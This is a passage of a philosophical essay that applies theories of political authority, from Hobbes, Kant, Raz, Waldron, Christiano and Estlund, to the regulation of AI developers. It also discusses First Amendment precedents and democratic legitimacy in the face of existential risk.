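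They might also suspect that the permits seem outrageous only because private people make bad regulators. Nobody elected you to inspect paint thinner, and nobody can appeal against your decision. Huemer replies with several variations on the village story in which he finds the villager's demands just as wrong. His reply is convincing for the demand for money but less so for inspections, where people may reasonably care a great deal whether the inspector is competent and answers to anyone.

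### Ball's case for a narrow exception

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, applies similar instincts to current policy in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He describes himself as a classical liberal in how he thinks and a conservative in what he loves, and he regards the state as a tragic necessity. He opposes pauses and bans on AI development and almost all other AI regulation, including laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and misinformation. He makes one exception, for catastrophes that people could cause by misusing advanced AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants. He is sceptical that AI itself will try to kill or enslave anyone.

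Ball gives several reasons for the exception. Large-scale death and destruction are very bad, and defending the country is a main reason for having a state. Companies also have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. If someone used an Anthropic model in an attack that did $5 trillion of damage, the company, which Ball values at $800 billion, could pay for less than a sixth of it. A catastrophe ten times worse than one that bankrupts a company would cost the company no more.

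His last reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the national security agencies will get involved whatever libertarians say. He expects them to try to take control of the technology and keep it from the public once they understand what these models can do. He points to the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an early example. He argues that libertarians who deny the risk will have no say when that happens. He would rather set up private institutions between the state and the AI labs, giving the government some control but not too much.

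Huemer's test supports the first and third reasons best. You may stop a neighbour from endangering your street, and you have a stronger case if he could never pay for the damage. The last reason, a prediction that the state will seize too much power, doesn't show that the state has a right to any lesser power. It gives people who fear the state a reason to write the rules themselves, but doing so could defeat their purpose if even modest oversight gave agencies a foothold they would not otherwise have had. One reader of Ball's essay warned that review before any catastrophe could become full control under a later administration.

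Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known case for leaving innovators alone in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless those who want to restrict one first show that it would do serious harm. In his view, society can deal with most problems as they appear, through lawsuits, existing law and people's own adaptation. He argued that governments that plan around the worst case prevent the best outcomes, and that nobody can identify the inventions that licensing prevented.

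Thierer also accepted that precaution can make sense when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He and Ball therefore disagree less about principle than about how much proof a restraint needs. When a chatbot gives bad tax advice, regulators can wait for complaints with little harm and learn something from them. Lawsuits don't work as well after an attack on a power grid, because the dead can't be compensated and the company may be bankrupt. Ball thinks current models already justify some rules, while a strict reading of Thierer's exception would make the government wait until the harm was imminent.

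### Liberties claimed in American law

A developer challenging these rules in an American court would rely on the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. The main precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. The government classed such software with weapons and required a licence to export it. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal district court held in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, is speech. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, because it forbade publication until an official gave permission.

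*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) sets out the test courts apply to a licence for speech. The rules must set clear standards and require a prompt decision, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. An appeals panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, but only on source code. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its export rules, and the litigation ended without a binding appellate ruling.

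Courts have since tended to accept that code can be expressive while letting governments regulate what it does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Another court let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors. Mark and Scher expect judges to protect the algorithms used to train AI, which engineers write and discuss much as Bernstein discussed Snuffle. They do not expect judges to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to exchange ideas.

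Whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs is a harder question, since they look like speech. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that they are nobody's speech in the constitutional sense. He reasons that the model has no rights, and that its developer built it to produce almost anything, so a particular answer does not express what the developer wanted to say. Mark and Scher agree that a model is unlikely to have speech rights, but they expect courts to protect text that people use a model to produce, as an amplified form of human speech. Readers also have First Amendment rights. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its authors had no First Amendment rights.

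If outputs do count as speech, a rule that applies regardless of content has to serve an important government interest. A rule aimed at particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few rules pass, but Mark and Scher think a rule against such instructions could. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to give legal training to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States.

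An outright ban on publication must meet a stricter test, which a court applied in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The Progressive, a magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Since the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government had needed to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A district judge in Wisconsin found that the government had shown this and stopped the article, reasoning that information able to destroy enough lives would also destroy free speech. Then a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it. The law that makes some nuclear research secret from the moment of its creation is still in force, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it is constitutional.

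Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme to classify AI research would need hard evidence of danger, and in September 2025 they thought none existed. The government would have more evidence to show a judge now, including the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged, but these incidents show far less danger than a hydrogen bomb poses. The Progressive case also shows how little a court order achieves once several people have the information. The same would be true of model weights that people had already downloaded.

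Some states have gone further than the First Amendment requires. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. The state may restrict them only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which extends the strict scrutiny test used in speech cases to hardware. The act also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls, so even its supporters accepted some regulation. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has since promoted a model version for other states.

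The act resembles Thierer's presumption in favour of the innovator, but it would not help a Montana lab against the Sanders and Casar bill, because a valid federal law overrides a state one. A later Montana legislature could also repeal it. Like the First Amendment, it allows restrictions when the government's reason is strong enough, whereas Nozick meant his side constraints to be firmer than that.

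### Property and danger need public rules

Huemer's test works best when everyone already knows who owns what. Suppose a lab trains a model on copies of a million books. It may have used its own computers as it pleased, or it may have taken something from the authors. We can't settle which by imagining the lab and the authors without a government. Someone has to decide whether training counts as copying and how long an author's rights last, and until then we can't say who is coercing whom.

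The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority develops this point from Raz. Many different sets of property rules could carry out the same principles of justice, but people can treat one another justly only if they follow the same set. Your community's rules therefore help determine what you owe your neighbours. This also weakens Simmons's comparison with an insurance company. You can turn down a policy and buy another, or none, but you can't respect your neighbour's property by following a different country's property law.

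A contributor to a symposium on Huemer's book at Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a philosophy blog, argued that if Huemer's arguments defeat the state's claim to authority, they also defeat the claims of private owners. An owner says that strangers have a duty to respect his claim, and that he may use force against those who don't, although they never agreed to it. Huemer denies the state much the same authority.

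Huemer could answer that we know, without consulting a statute, that taking someone's home is wrong. That is plausible for homes, but much less so for patents, model weights and the right to run a company with limited liability. Under limited liability, the victims of a disaster can usually claim only against the company, and its shareholders keep their other wealth. Two business partners could not impose that on strangers by private agreement. An AI company that relies on limited liability has accepted help that no private person could give, so it is in a weak position to object to safety conditions on that help.

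The objection also applies to danger. Locke conceded that people judge badly in their own case, and he thought government was the proper remedy. If every neighbour may act on their own view of how much dynamite is too much, the most frightened or best armed will set the limit for everyone. Informed people disagree far more about AI than about dynamite. A government that publishes a threshold for training runs gives developers one rule they can know in advance, while a private person who announced one could not expect anyone to follow it. Kant went further, concluding that people have a duty to live under public law.

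Simmons finds gaps in Kant's reasoning. If most people already live securely under a state, someone who stays outside it but respects their rights poses very little threat to them. And even if everyone ought to join some state, it doesn't follow that the state that claims the territory where you live has a right to rule you. Huemer thinks that competing protection agencies and private arbitrators might supply law without a state. Customers would sign real contracts, and the agencies would insist on settling disputes peacefully because fighting is expensive.

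Both replies suit ordinary life better than catastrophe. A lab whose model could shut down hospitals across a country is a threat to others in a way that a hermit who keeps to himself may not be. An agency that protected the lab would collect the lab's fees while the customers of every other agency shared the risk, and after a disaster the agency might be no more able to pay than the lab. This is the incentive problem Ball raises, and private contracts do not solve it.

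So the case for public rules is strongest for the dangers that people may already resist by force under Huemer's test. Even for these dangers, Huemer's lifeboat example limits how much force is justified once the boat is safe, and a government that wants to do more than prevent the disaster needs another justification. A common safety test for dangerous models would stay within that limit more easily than a pause that lasts until a department is fully staffed.

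## The view that public authority gives a rule its force

Huemer judges an official's act by whether a private person could rightly do the same in the official's place. Thomas Hobbes, Immanuel Kant and Joseph Raz agree on little, but each gives a reason why the source of a rule can matter, apart from its content. If any of them is right, a safety threshold for AI models could bind a developer when a public agency announces it, even though the same threshold from a neighbour or a rival company would not.

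### Hobbes on commands and advice

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined law as a command, as opposed to advice, from someone the hearer was already obliged to obey. In any state, this is the sovereign, which may be one man or an assembly. Scholars can only advise, and Hobbes included himself, writing that though his account of the moral virtues was "evident Truth", publishing it did not make it law. A safety standard signed by the world's best AI researchers would likewise be advice, even if every word were correct. If a legislature adopted it, developers would have to follow it because the legislature had commanded it.

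Hobbes agreed with the lawyers of his day that law can never be contrary to reason, but he asked whose reason they meant. If everyone's private reason counted, he argued, the law would contain as many contradictions as the teaching in the universities. The judge Edward Coke had proposed the trained reason of experienced lawyers. Hobbes replied that long study can also entrench mistakes, and that people who study equally hard still disagree. AI researchers who have thought for years about the risk of catastrophe also disagree. Hobbes concluded that somebody has to decide, and that only the sovereign's decision counts as law.

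Hobbes went further in chapter 30 of *Leviathan* and claimed that no law can be unjust. He argued that subjects have authorised whatever the sovereign does, so they have all willed each law. He compared laws to the rules of a game, which wrong none of the players who agreed to them. But he thought a law could still be bad. A good law, in his view, is necessary for the people's good and is clear, which above all requires the lawmaker to explain why it exists. He also compared laws to hedges, which are there to keep travellers on the road, not to stop them. He thought that unnecessary laws were traps for money and that long ones created more ambiguity.

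A Hobbesian could therefore criticize the Sanders and Casar bill for banning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, either because the phrase is obscure or because it would restrict developers whose work posed no danger. But if Congress passed the bill, a Hobbesian could not call it unjust or tell developers to ignore it. Developers also could not rely on their own reading of the phrase. Hobbes held that only people appointed by the sovereign may interpret the law, because otherwise a crafty interpreter would become the legislator.

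The comparison with a game is weak, because players choose to play and most people never chose their government. Hobbes answered that a promise of obedience counts even when made to a conqueror to save one's life. He also held that a conqueror who keeps the old laws in place becomes their author, so on his view the general's copied licensing law is fully law once people submit to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the complaint that Hobbes may have failed to distinguish legitimate authority from the mere exercise of power.

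Hobbes did accept one limit on the sovereign's authority. It lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect its subjects, because they never give up the right to preserve themselves. A government that could no longer defend its people against attacks by AI systems would lose its claim to their obedience, including obedience to its AI laws.

Hobbes was right that people who disagree about danger need someone to settle the matter, but the settlement can still be unjust. A referee's decision ends the argument on the pitch even if the referee has cheated one of the teams.

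### Kant on why no private person may draw the line

Kant agreed with Hobbes that political authority begins with public institutions, whereas Locke thought individuals already had it and transferred it to government. Hobbes's argument depends on how dangerous people are to one another without a government, but Kant thought even well-meaning people would need one. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) reconstructs Kant's reasons as defects in any condition without public law.

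If you fence off a field and declare it yours, you claim to put everyone else under a duty to keep out. Your choice alone can't create that duty, because nobody is born with the right to command anybody else. A public body acting in everyone's name can recognize your claim without making the others subject to you.

The content of your right is also indeterminate. Honest neighbours can disagree with you about where the boundary runs, and none of you has to accept another's reading. The last defect is a lack of assurance. You have no duty to keep off your neighbour's land without a guarantee that your neighbour will keep off yours, and neither of you can provide that guarantee alone.

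The same indeterminacy arises with dangerous AI models. Nearly everyone agrees that a developer may not expose strangers to an unreasonable risk. But suppose a lab thinks it reasonable to release a useful model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of shutting down a hospital, while the hospital's patients would accept no more than 1 in a million. More testing won't settle this, because the two sides agree about the facts. If the lab goes ahead, it decides how much danger the patients must live with, and if the patients seize the lab's servers, they decide what the lab may do with its own property. A philanthropist who announced a compromise of 1 in 100,000 would have no more right to impose it than either side has to impose its own limit.

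On Kant's view, only a body that acts for both patients and developers can set a figure without subjecting one group to the other. Acting for both is Kant's candidate for what Huemer asked for, a fact about the state that explains why it may do what a private person may not.

Real rules tend to use cruder measures, such as the computing thresholds in the Sanders and Casar bill and S. 2938. No experiment could show that danger begins at exactly one figure, so a legislature has to choose a number from a reasonable range, as it does for a speed limit or a voting age. Once it has chosen, a lab that substitutes its own number is claiming a right to decide for everybody else.

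Some rights are determinate even without a state, though. Kant held that people have a right to their own bodies whether or not a state exists. If a model was certain to kill hospital patients, no reasonable interpretation of anyone's rights would allow its release, and an agency's permission wouldn't make releasing it right. The argument about assurance also works less well for danger than for property. If your neighbour trespasses on your field, you may no longer have a duty to keep off his. But a lab still has a duty to patients when a rival lab is reckless, because the patients have done nothing to it.

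According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, Kant defended the state's authority to decide, in the name of the people, which particular laws make up justice in each country. He also wanted the public to criticize the state freely to prompt reform. A lab that thinks a threshold absurd may therefore publish its evidence and lobby for a change, but it must comply with the threshold in the meantime.

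A sceptic will point out that a public body is made of people, so a lab under its rules is still subject to someone's choice. Kantians answer that officials may use their powers only for the purposes of their office. An official who raises the threshold to suit a friend's company is acting as a private person, so the Kantian argument does not justify the decision. How often officials do this is an empirical question. Democrats have a separate argument about whether the people subject to the rules must choose the rule-makers.

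### Raz's three theses

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks how anyone can be justified in demanding that we subject our will to theirs. His answer, first set out fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is called the service conception because it justifies authority by what authority does for the people under it. An arbitrator is a good model, as when two companies disputing a late delivery ask one to settle the matter and agree to accept the result.

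Under the dependence thesis, the arbitrator should decide on the basis of reasons that already apply to the two companies, such as the terms of the contract and who caused the delay. An AI agency should likewise base its orders on reasons that already apply to developers. Those reasons include the duty not to endanger strangers, so the orders need not serve the developers' interests. The thesis rules out an order whose real purpose is to enlarge the agency's budget.

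The normal justification thesis is a test of whether somebody has authority over you. The usual way to pass it is to show that you would comply better with the reasons that apply to you by treating that person's directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

Under the pre-emption thesis, an authority's directive replaces some of your original reasons for acting, as a promise does. A company that loses an arbitration over a late delivery can't weigh the lateness against the award, because the arbitrator already considered it and the company would be counting it twice.

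Suppose a lab gets 2 in 10 of its release decisions wrong, either by releasing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one, and an agency gets 1 in 10 wrong. Over 100 decisions, the lab makes 20 mistakes on its own and 10 if it always follows the agency. If it follows the agency only when it agrees, it still makes 20, because it is acting on its own judgment every time. If their mistakes are independent, the two will disagree in about 26 cases and the agency will be right in 18 of them, so the lab does better by following the agency even when it disagrees.

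But the lab is right in the other 8 disagreements, and it would do better still if it could pick those out. If it overrides the agency only in the 6 cases where it feels surest, and is right in 5 of them, its total falls from 10 mistakes to 6. Raz partly allowed for this by distinguishing clear mistakes from great ones. If whole numbers add up to a fraction, the mistake is clear even if it is tiny, while an answer that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone redoes the sum. He left room for the view that a clearly mistaken directive doesn't bind. An order that names the wrong model would be an example.

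But a lab that loses money every week it waits will probably feel sure too often. If it overrides the agency 13 times and is still right only 5 times, its total rises to 13 mistakes, and it would have done better to obey.

These sums also treat all mistakes as equally bad. If the lab's 20 mistakes were all needless delays and the agency's 10 were all releases of dangerous models, the lab would be the safer guide. Anyone applying Raz's test to a real agency would have to look at both the number and the kinds of mistakes it makes.

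### When the lab knows more than the agency

The labs may well be better judges than the agency, because they built the models and have often tested them for months before any official sees them. Suppose the figures are reversed, so that the lab misjudges 10 of every 100 release decisions and the agency misjudges 20. Obeying the agency would then double the lab's mistakes, so the agency's judgment gives it no authority over this lab's release decisions.

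Raz accepts this consequence. Governments claim authority over everyone in their territory on almost any subject, but in his view they have only as much as the normal justification thesis gives them, which varies by person and subject. In *The Morality of Freedom* he suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even if most people are. An AI agency could therefore bind a start-up that misjudges 3 decisions in 10 but not the lab that misjudges 1 in 10. It might still bind that lab on how to protect its data centre from foreign spies, a subject the agency may understand better.

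Every lab will want to think of itself as the pharmacologist. Officials can't easily tell from outside which of them are right, so they may be justified in enforcing one law on all labs, even on a lab that has no duty to obey it.

The agency can also have authority because it can coordinate the labs, even if it knows no more about models than they do. Suppose five labs would each prefer to test every new model for an extra 60 days. A lab that waits alone loses customers to rivals that tested less, and the public is hardly any safer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists think political authority exists partly to solve assurance problems like this one. If the agency orders all five to wait, each can do what it already had reason to do. For this to work, the agency needs enough power for each lab to expect the others to comply.

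Some labs might prefer to go ahead while everyone else waits. They would gain commercially by cheating, but Raz's test counts all the reasons that apply to a lab, including its duties to the public, so the order can bind them too. They may need the threat of a penalty before they comply.

Competition also affects the lab's error rate. The lab might misjudge 1 decision in 10 when it has time to think, but 3 in 10 when a rival is about to launch. An agency that misjudges 2 in 10 would be the better guide in the second case. The normal justification thesis compares following orders with what the lab would actually achieve by its own efforts, so the relevant error rate is the lab's rate under competition.

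The coordination argument supports only the rules that labs need to share, such as a waiting period or a common test. It does not show that the agency is right when it calls a particular model dangerous after the 60 days. The argument is also weak if the agency cannot regulate two of the five labs, because the three that comply may lose the market to the two that don't.

Ehrenberg applies Raz's theory to a similar conflict in medicine, where a government tells doctors to do something that may breach their oath. The doctors are experts on medicine, while the government is expert at coordinating what people do. Treating each as competent in its own field avoids deciding which knows best in general, and the same approach suits AI labs and their regulators.

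### Darwall's objection

The philosopher Stephen Darwall doubts that being a good guide could ever give someone a right to command. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) sets out Darwall's main example, in which a man saving for retirement would do better to follow a financial expert's instructions and has no sufficient reason not to. He seems to meet the condition in the normal justification thesis. Yet the expert has no right to order him to buy a particular fund, and although it may be foolish of him to buy a boat instead, he wouldn't be disobeying anyone.

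Darwall thinks authority involves a standing to make demands and to hold people to account. If a man steps on your foot, anyone can point out that he is hurting you, but you can also demand that he get off, because it is your foot. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall argues that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A bribe might give you a reason to admire a terrible singer, but it wouldn't make the singing admirable. Similarly, the benefits of treating someone as an authority don't make that person one. A private testing company might judge AI models better than any government agency, but it still wouldn't have the authority to forbid a lab to release one.

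Raz agreed that the financial expert has no authority, but denied that she meets his test. Once she has named the fund, the saver should believe her, and he then knows as much as she does about which fund to buy, so he no longer gains anything by treating her opinion as an order. Raz thought the test isn't met when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it expresses an expert's opinion. It can be met when the instruction itself changes what people ought to do, as when a legislature tells everyone to drive on the left or fixes a previously vague boundary. Raz also repeated that meeting the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for authority.

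This reply defends the theory against the example, but it weakens the case for an agency whose only advantage is its better record. Like Wolff's passenger on the sinking ship, a lab that believes the agency's report about a dangerous model should act because of the danger, and the order adds little reason to. The agency that misjudges only 1 decision in 10 starts to look like a very good adviser. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd goes further, arguing that legitimate governments are only experts on duties people already have, though few theorists agree. Raz could answer that an order still helps a lab whose eagerness to launch keeps it from believing the report.

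An agency has a stronger claim to authority when it sets a waiting period or picks a threshold, because a lab can't work out the common rule for itself before someone has made it. Kant also gave public bodies this job, but his reason was that no private person may impose a rule on others, while Raz's is that a shared rule helps people act well. If a threshold is so badly chosen that labs would do better without it, they have no duty to respect it on Raz's argument, but on Kant's they probably do, unless it falls outside any reasonable reading of people's rights.

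In 2006, Raz added the explicit condition that the matter must be one on which acting correctly is more important than deciding for yourself. Few people, for example, would want even an infallible official to choose their spouse. Whether to talk to a companion chatbot may also be a choice that lonely adults should make for themselves, but whether to release a model that could shut down hospitals is not such a choice, because the danger falls on other people.

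He also considered whether political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent or membership of a community, but required neither. This is unlikely to satisfy Darwall's supporters, because an agency could then gain authority over people when its only connection to them is that it is useful. Even if the thesis fails as an account of authority, it is still a good test of whether following an agency is sensible.

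### A new agency without expertise

Suppose Congress sets up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and staffs it with people who have never trained a large model. In its first month, the department orders every developer to wait 60 days before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also forbids one lab from releasing its new model, because the department's testers think the model can break into hospital networks. The lab's testers are better, and they think it can't.

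For Hobbes both orders bind, provided the department is acting on powers Congress gave it. The department's ignorance would be a failure of the sovereign's duty. In *Leviathan* he wrote that a monarch must choose the ablest advisers, those who know most and have least to gain from giving bad advice. These qualities are hard to find together in AI, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the labs or own shares in them. Hobbes also saw that an ignorant ruler will struggle to recognize an expert, because it takes knowledge of a subject to tell who else has it. He suggested looking for long practice and consistently good results, and he preferred that the ruler hear each adviser's reasons separately, so that envy and oratory had less influence.

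On Kant's view, the waiting period binds as long as 60 days is a reasonable figure and the department chose it on behalf of everyone. The order against the single lab is harder to defend. How much risk patients must bear is a matter for public decision, but the department can't make a model dangerous by deciding that it is. Courts also decide questions of fact, though, and the innocent people they sometimes convict are still supposed to appeal rather than escape. Likewise, the lab should appeal rather than defy the order. But if the department knows so little that its refusals have no connection with danger, it is no longer applying a public standard, and the lab is subject to the guesses of the department's staff.

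On Raz's view, too, the waiting period could bind from the first day if the other labs can be expected to comply. The ban on the single model probably doesn't bind that early, because Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority is a better guide than they are. Even an excellent new department would lack this kind of authority until it had given them evidence. They need not follow its reasoning, and Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on whether a superintelligent AI could ever rightly govern people, notes that Raz asks only that subjects be able to assess an authority's record. A department could start to build a record by publishing its predictions about models and, later, how those predictions turned out.

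The lab would still be unwise to ignore the department's warning. If the lab misjudges 1 decision in 10 and the department 2 in 10, and their mistakes are independent, the department will be right in about 3 of every 10 disagreements. That is a high risk for the lab to take when a mistake could shut down a hospital. So even if the lab has no duty to obey the order, the warning is a good reason to hold the model back and test it again.

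## The view that democratic decision confers authority

Even if the new department published its predictions for ten years and they turned out better than any lab's, a developer could still ask who put it in charge. Raz does not require that people choose the authorities over them, and Kant thought a public body could act in everyone's name without an election. Many democratic theorists disagree. They hold that a law can bind even the people who voted against it, because those people had an equal part in making it, though they differ on why an equal part should matter so much.

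### Waldron on voting when people disagree

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people disagree about what justice requires but still need a common decision. Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, explains the term by comparison with scarcity. If there were plenty of everything, nobody would need rules for sharing it fairly. Likewise, people would not need to vote together on how much risk an AI developer may impose if they all agreed on the limit, or if each town could set its own without affecting the next.

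In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who lost a political argument and still thinks, not unreasonably, that the decision is wrong. Repeating the arguments for the decision won't satisfy her, because she wants to know why some five hundred legislators should decide a matter that affects her and a quarter of a billion other people, and why the legislators who agreed with her didn't count for more. Waldron answers that she had the same say as everyone else in choosing the legislators, and that majority voting then gave each legislator's opinion the most weight it could have while counting them all equally.

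Suppose 299 of 500 legislators vote for a pause on large training runs and 201 vote against. If the pause needed 60 percent to pass, the 201 would win, and each of their votes would count for more than each vote in favor. An engineer who thinks the pause would be a disaster might like that rule, but she can't offer it to the pause's supporters as a fair way to settle their disagreement.

An instrumentalist such as Arneson would choose whichever procedure gives the best results. Waldron thinks this begs the question, since people would first have to agree on which results are best. The political theorist Charles Beitz objected that respect for people also depends on what a decision does to them. Waldron accepts that this is one meaning of respect, but he thinks a society can't use it to choose a procedure while its members disagree about which outcomes are respectful.

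Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, replies that disagreement alone does not oblige a government to be neutral. Governments take sides on whether to inspect reactors, even though some people object. Waldron's supporters need to explain why the choice of a voting rule is different. Their best answer is probably that people who lose a fair vote can accept an inspection law they dislike, but have much less reason to accept a voting rule designed to make them lose.

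Latham-Gambi thinks Waldron's argument depends more on the need to act together than on disagreement. Drawing lots would also be fair, but it isn't a way for a community to decide something together. On this reading, people who follow a law they voted against show that they still belong to the community that made it. The duty to follow the law also applies when the law is unclear. A developer who isn't sure what "could lead to" superintelligence means would have to work out in good faith what the law requires, even if a more convenient reading were available.

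Waldron sets limits on what a majority may decide. If a lifeboat is overcrowded and somebody must go overboard, the passengers may not vote on who goes, but they may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or asking the oldest to go. Similarly, a legislature could choose a safety test for every lab, but a vote to close one lab that legislators disliked would be too much like voting a passenger overboard.

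Waldron also thinks that no majority is entitled to impose its will on others unless certain rights are in place. *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy* gives free speech and freedom of association as the most obvious examples. But he doubts that judges should have the last word on such rights. Supreme Court justices also decide by majority, so five can outvote four, yet they represent nobody and have no claim of their own to an equal say. If a court struck down an AI licensing law on a disputed reading of the First Amendment, Waldron would say that the question had moved to a body with less right to answer it.

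All this assumes that elections and the legislature work reasonably well. Waldron accepts that the United States may be an exception. *The Dignity of Legislation*, a London Review of Books review of one of his books, said that anyone who had followed the then-recent impeachment of a president would find it hard to associate Congress with dignity. The Senate also usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a bill, which gives opponents of new AI laws an advantage they should not have under Waldron's principle.

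### Christiano on public equality

A developer might accept that a vote was fair but ask why that should outweigh an unjust result. The philosopher Thomas Christiano answers that justice must be seen to be done. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, people are fallible and biased, and they disagree about which policies treat everyone as equals. Citizens therefore cannot all see from a disputed policy that their society gives their interests equal weight, but an equal vote lets even the losers see this.

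A lab that secretly continues training during a democratically chosen pause therefore wrongs its fellow citizens, even if its model is safe, because it claims a right to decide for everyone. Peter Singer, who made a similar argument in the 1970s, compared people who disobey democratic decisions to dictators, since they would have demanded obedience if they had won. Christiano's argument also applies to experts. Raz's pharmacologist may not owe the government obedience on drug safety, but she has only one vote and owes other voters the same respect as anyone else does.

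The assembly's authority ends where it violates the equality that gave it authority. Christiano thinks public equality also requires freedom of conscience, speech and association, and freedom in private pursuits. A majority that denied these to some citizens would be publicly treating them as inferiors. The assembly would therefore have no authority to forbid critics of the AI department to publish, for example. A pause on all large training runs might be foolish, but it treats nobody as an inferior, so it would probably be binding. A ban on companion chatbots for adults is a harder case, because its supporters would call it product safety, while some users would say the state was interfering with their choice of friends.

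Critics ask why being seen to be equal should take priority over other kinds of justice. Someone whose business was ruined by a bad law may take little comfort in knowing that everyone had an equal vote. The argument also fits legislation better than the work of officials. The encyclopedia suggests that the legitimacy of executive and judicial functions may depend partly on how well they are carried out. Congress could therefore have democratic authority to create an AI department, but the legitimacy of the department's finding that a particular model is dangerous would still depend partly on the department's competence.

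### Estlund on votes, coins and experts

The philosopher David Estlund points out that tossing a coin is fair too. If fairness were enough, a legislature could toss a coin to decide whether a lab may release a model that might shut down hospitals. Christiano can reply that a vote treats everyone's judgment as worth counting, unlike a coin toss, which ignores everyone's equally. Estlund thinks the quality of the decisions must matter as well.

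Estlund rejects the inference that the best judges should rule, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Darwall's point about the financial expert is similar. Estlund also objects that if correct decisions were all that mattered, people who thought a decision wrong would have no good reason to treat it as binding.

His own test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, applies to procedures. A legitimate procedure must do better than a random one and be the best available or close to it, and it must be possible to show this in terms that every qualified point of view can accept. Crazy or vicious views do not count as qualified. The test's results depend heavily on where that line is drawn, as with every theory that requires reasons acceptable to all.

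Suppose a panel of the ten most respected AI researchers would make better release decisions than Congress. Many reasonable people would object that most of the panel had worked for a few companies, or that nobody agrees on who the ten are. If their objection counts as qualified, the panel has no authority over them, even if its decisions are better. An elected legislature can have authority despite making worse decisions than the panel, as long as it does better than chance.

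Whether majority voting beats a coin toss depends partly on how likely each voter is to be right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that when people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, adding voters makes the majority more reliable if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. If each of 101 voters has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time, and with 1,001 voters the figure is above 99 percent. If each has a 45 percent chance, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 16 percent of the time. Voters who all get their opinions from the same broadcaster don't vote independently, so a large electorate may contain much less information than its size suggests.

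### Would people trade their votes for a lower risk of extinction?

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that voters judge the largest dangers well enough. Their argument uses John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be or which generation they will be in. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political liberty, which includes one vote each and equal access to office. Porter and Gibbons reply that people in the original position would also want every earlier generation to have kept the risk of human extinction low, and that democracies may be bad at this.

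A single vote almost never changes an election, so few voters find it worthwhile to study a technical subject. Voters also have little incentive to give up comfortable but mistaken beliefs, and may lose friends if they do. Politicians get credit for benefits that arrive before the next election, while the costs can fall on people who can't yet vote.

Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably permanent, over the next century. If another political system could reduce this to 1 in 7, it would save humanity's future in about 2.4 percent of cases. A person who didn't know which century they would live in might well give up their vote for that.

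Nobody knows of such a system, and Porter and Gibbons don't claim to. They want Rawls's theory to permit experiments, such as giving informed voters more influence, as long as everyone keeps freedom of conscience and the other basic liberties. They say only that the risk of extinction is a significant reason to stop requiring democracy, and that other reasons might outweigh it. They leave aside one such reason, Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect.

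The results of the experiments would be hard to interpret. As Porter and Gibbons admit, researchers can't wait for an extinction to compare how different governments handle it. Researchers would have to judge each system by how it dealt with smaller problems, such as ordinary pandemics. A failed experiment might also be hard to end, because the people with the strongest reason to end it would have lost some of their votes. The argument is also less secure for AI than for asteroids or nuclear war, because Rawls lets the people in the original position use only well-established facts, and Porter and Gibbons list misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) among the risks whose status is still in dispute.

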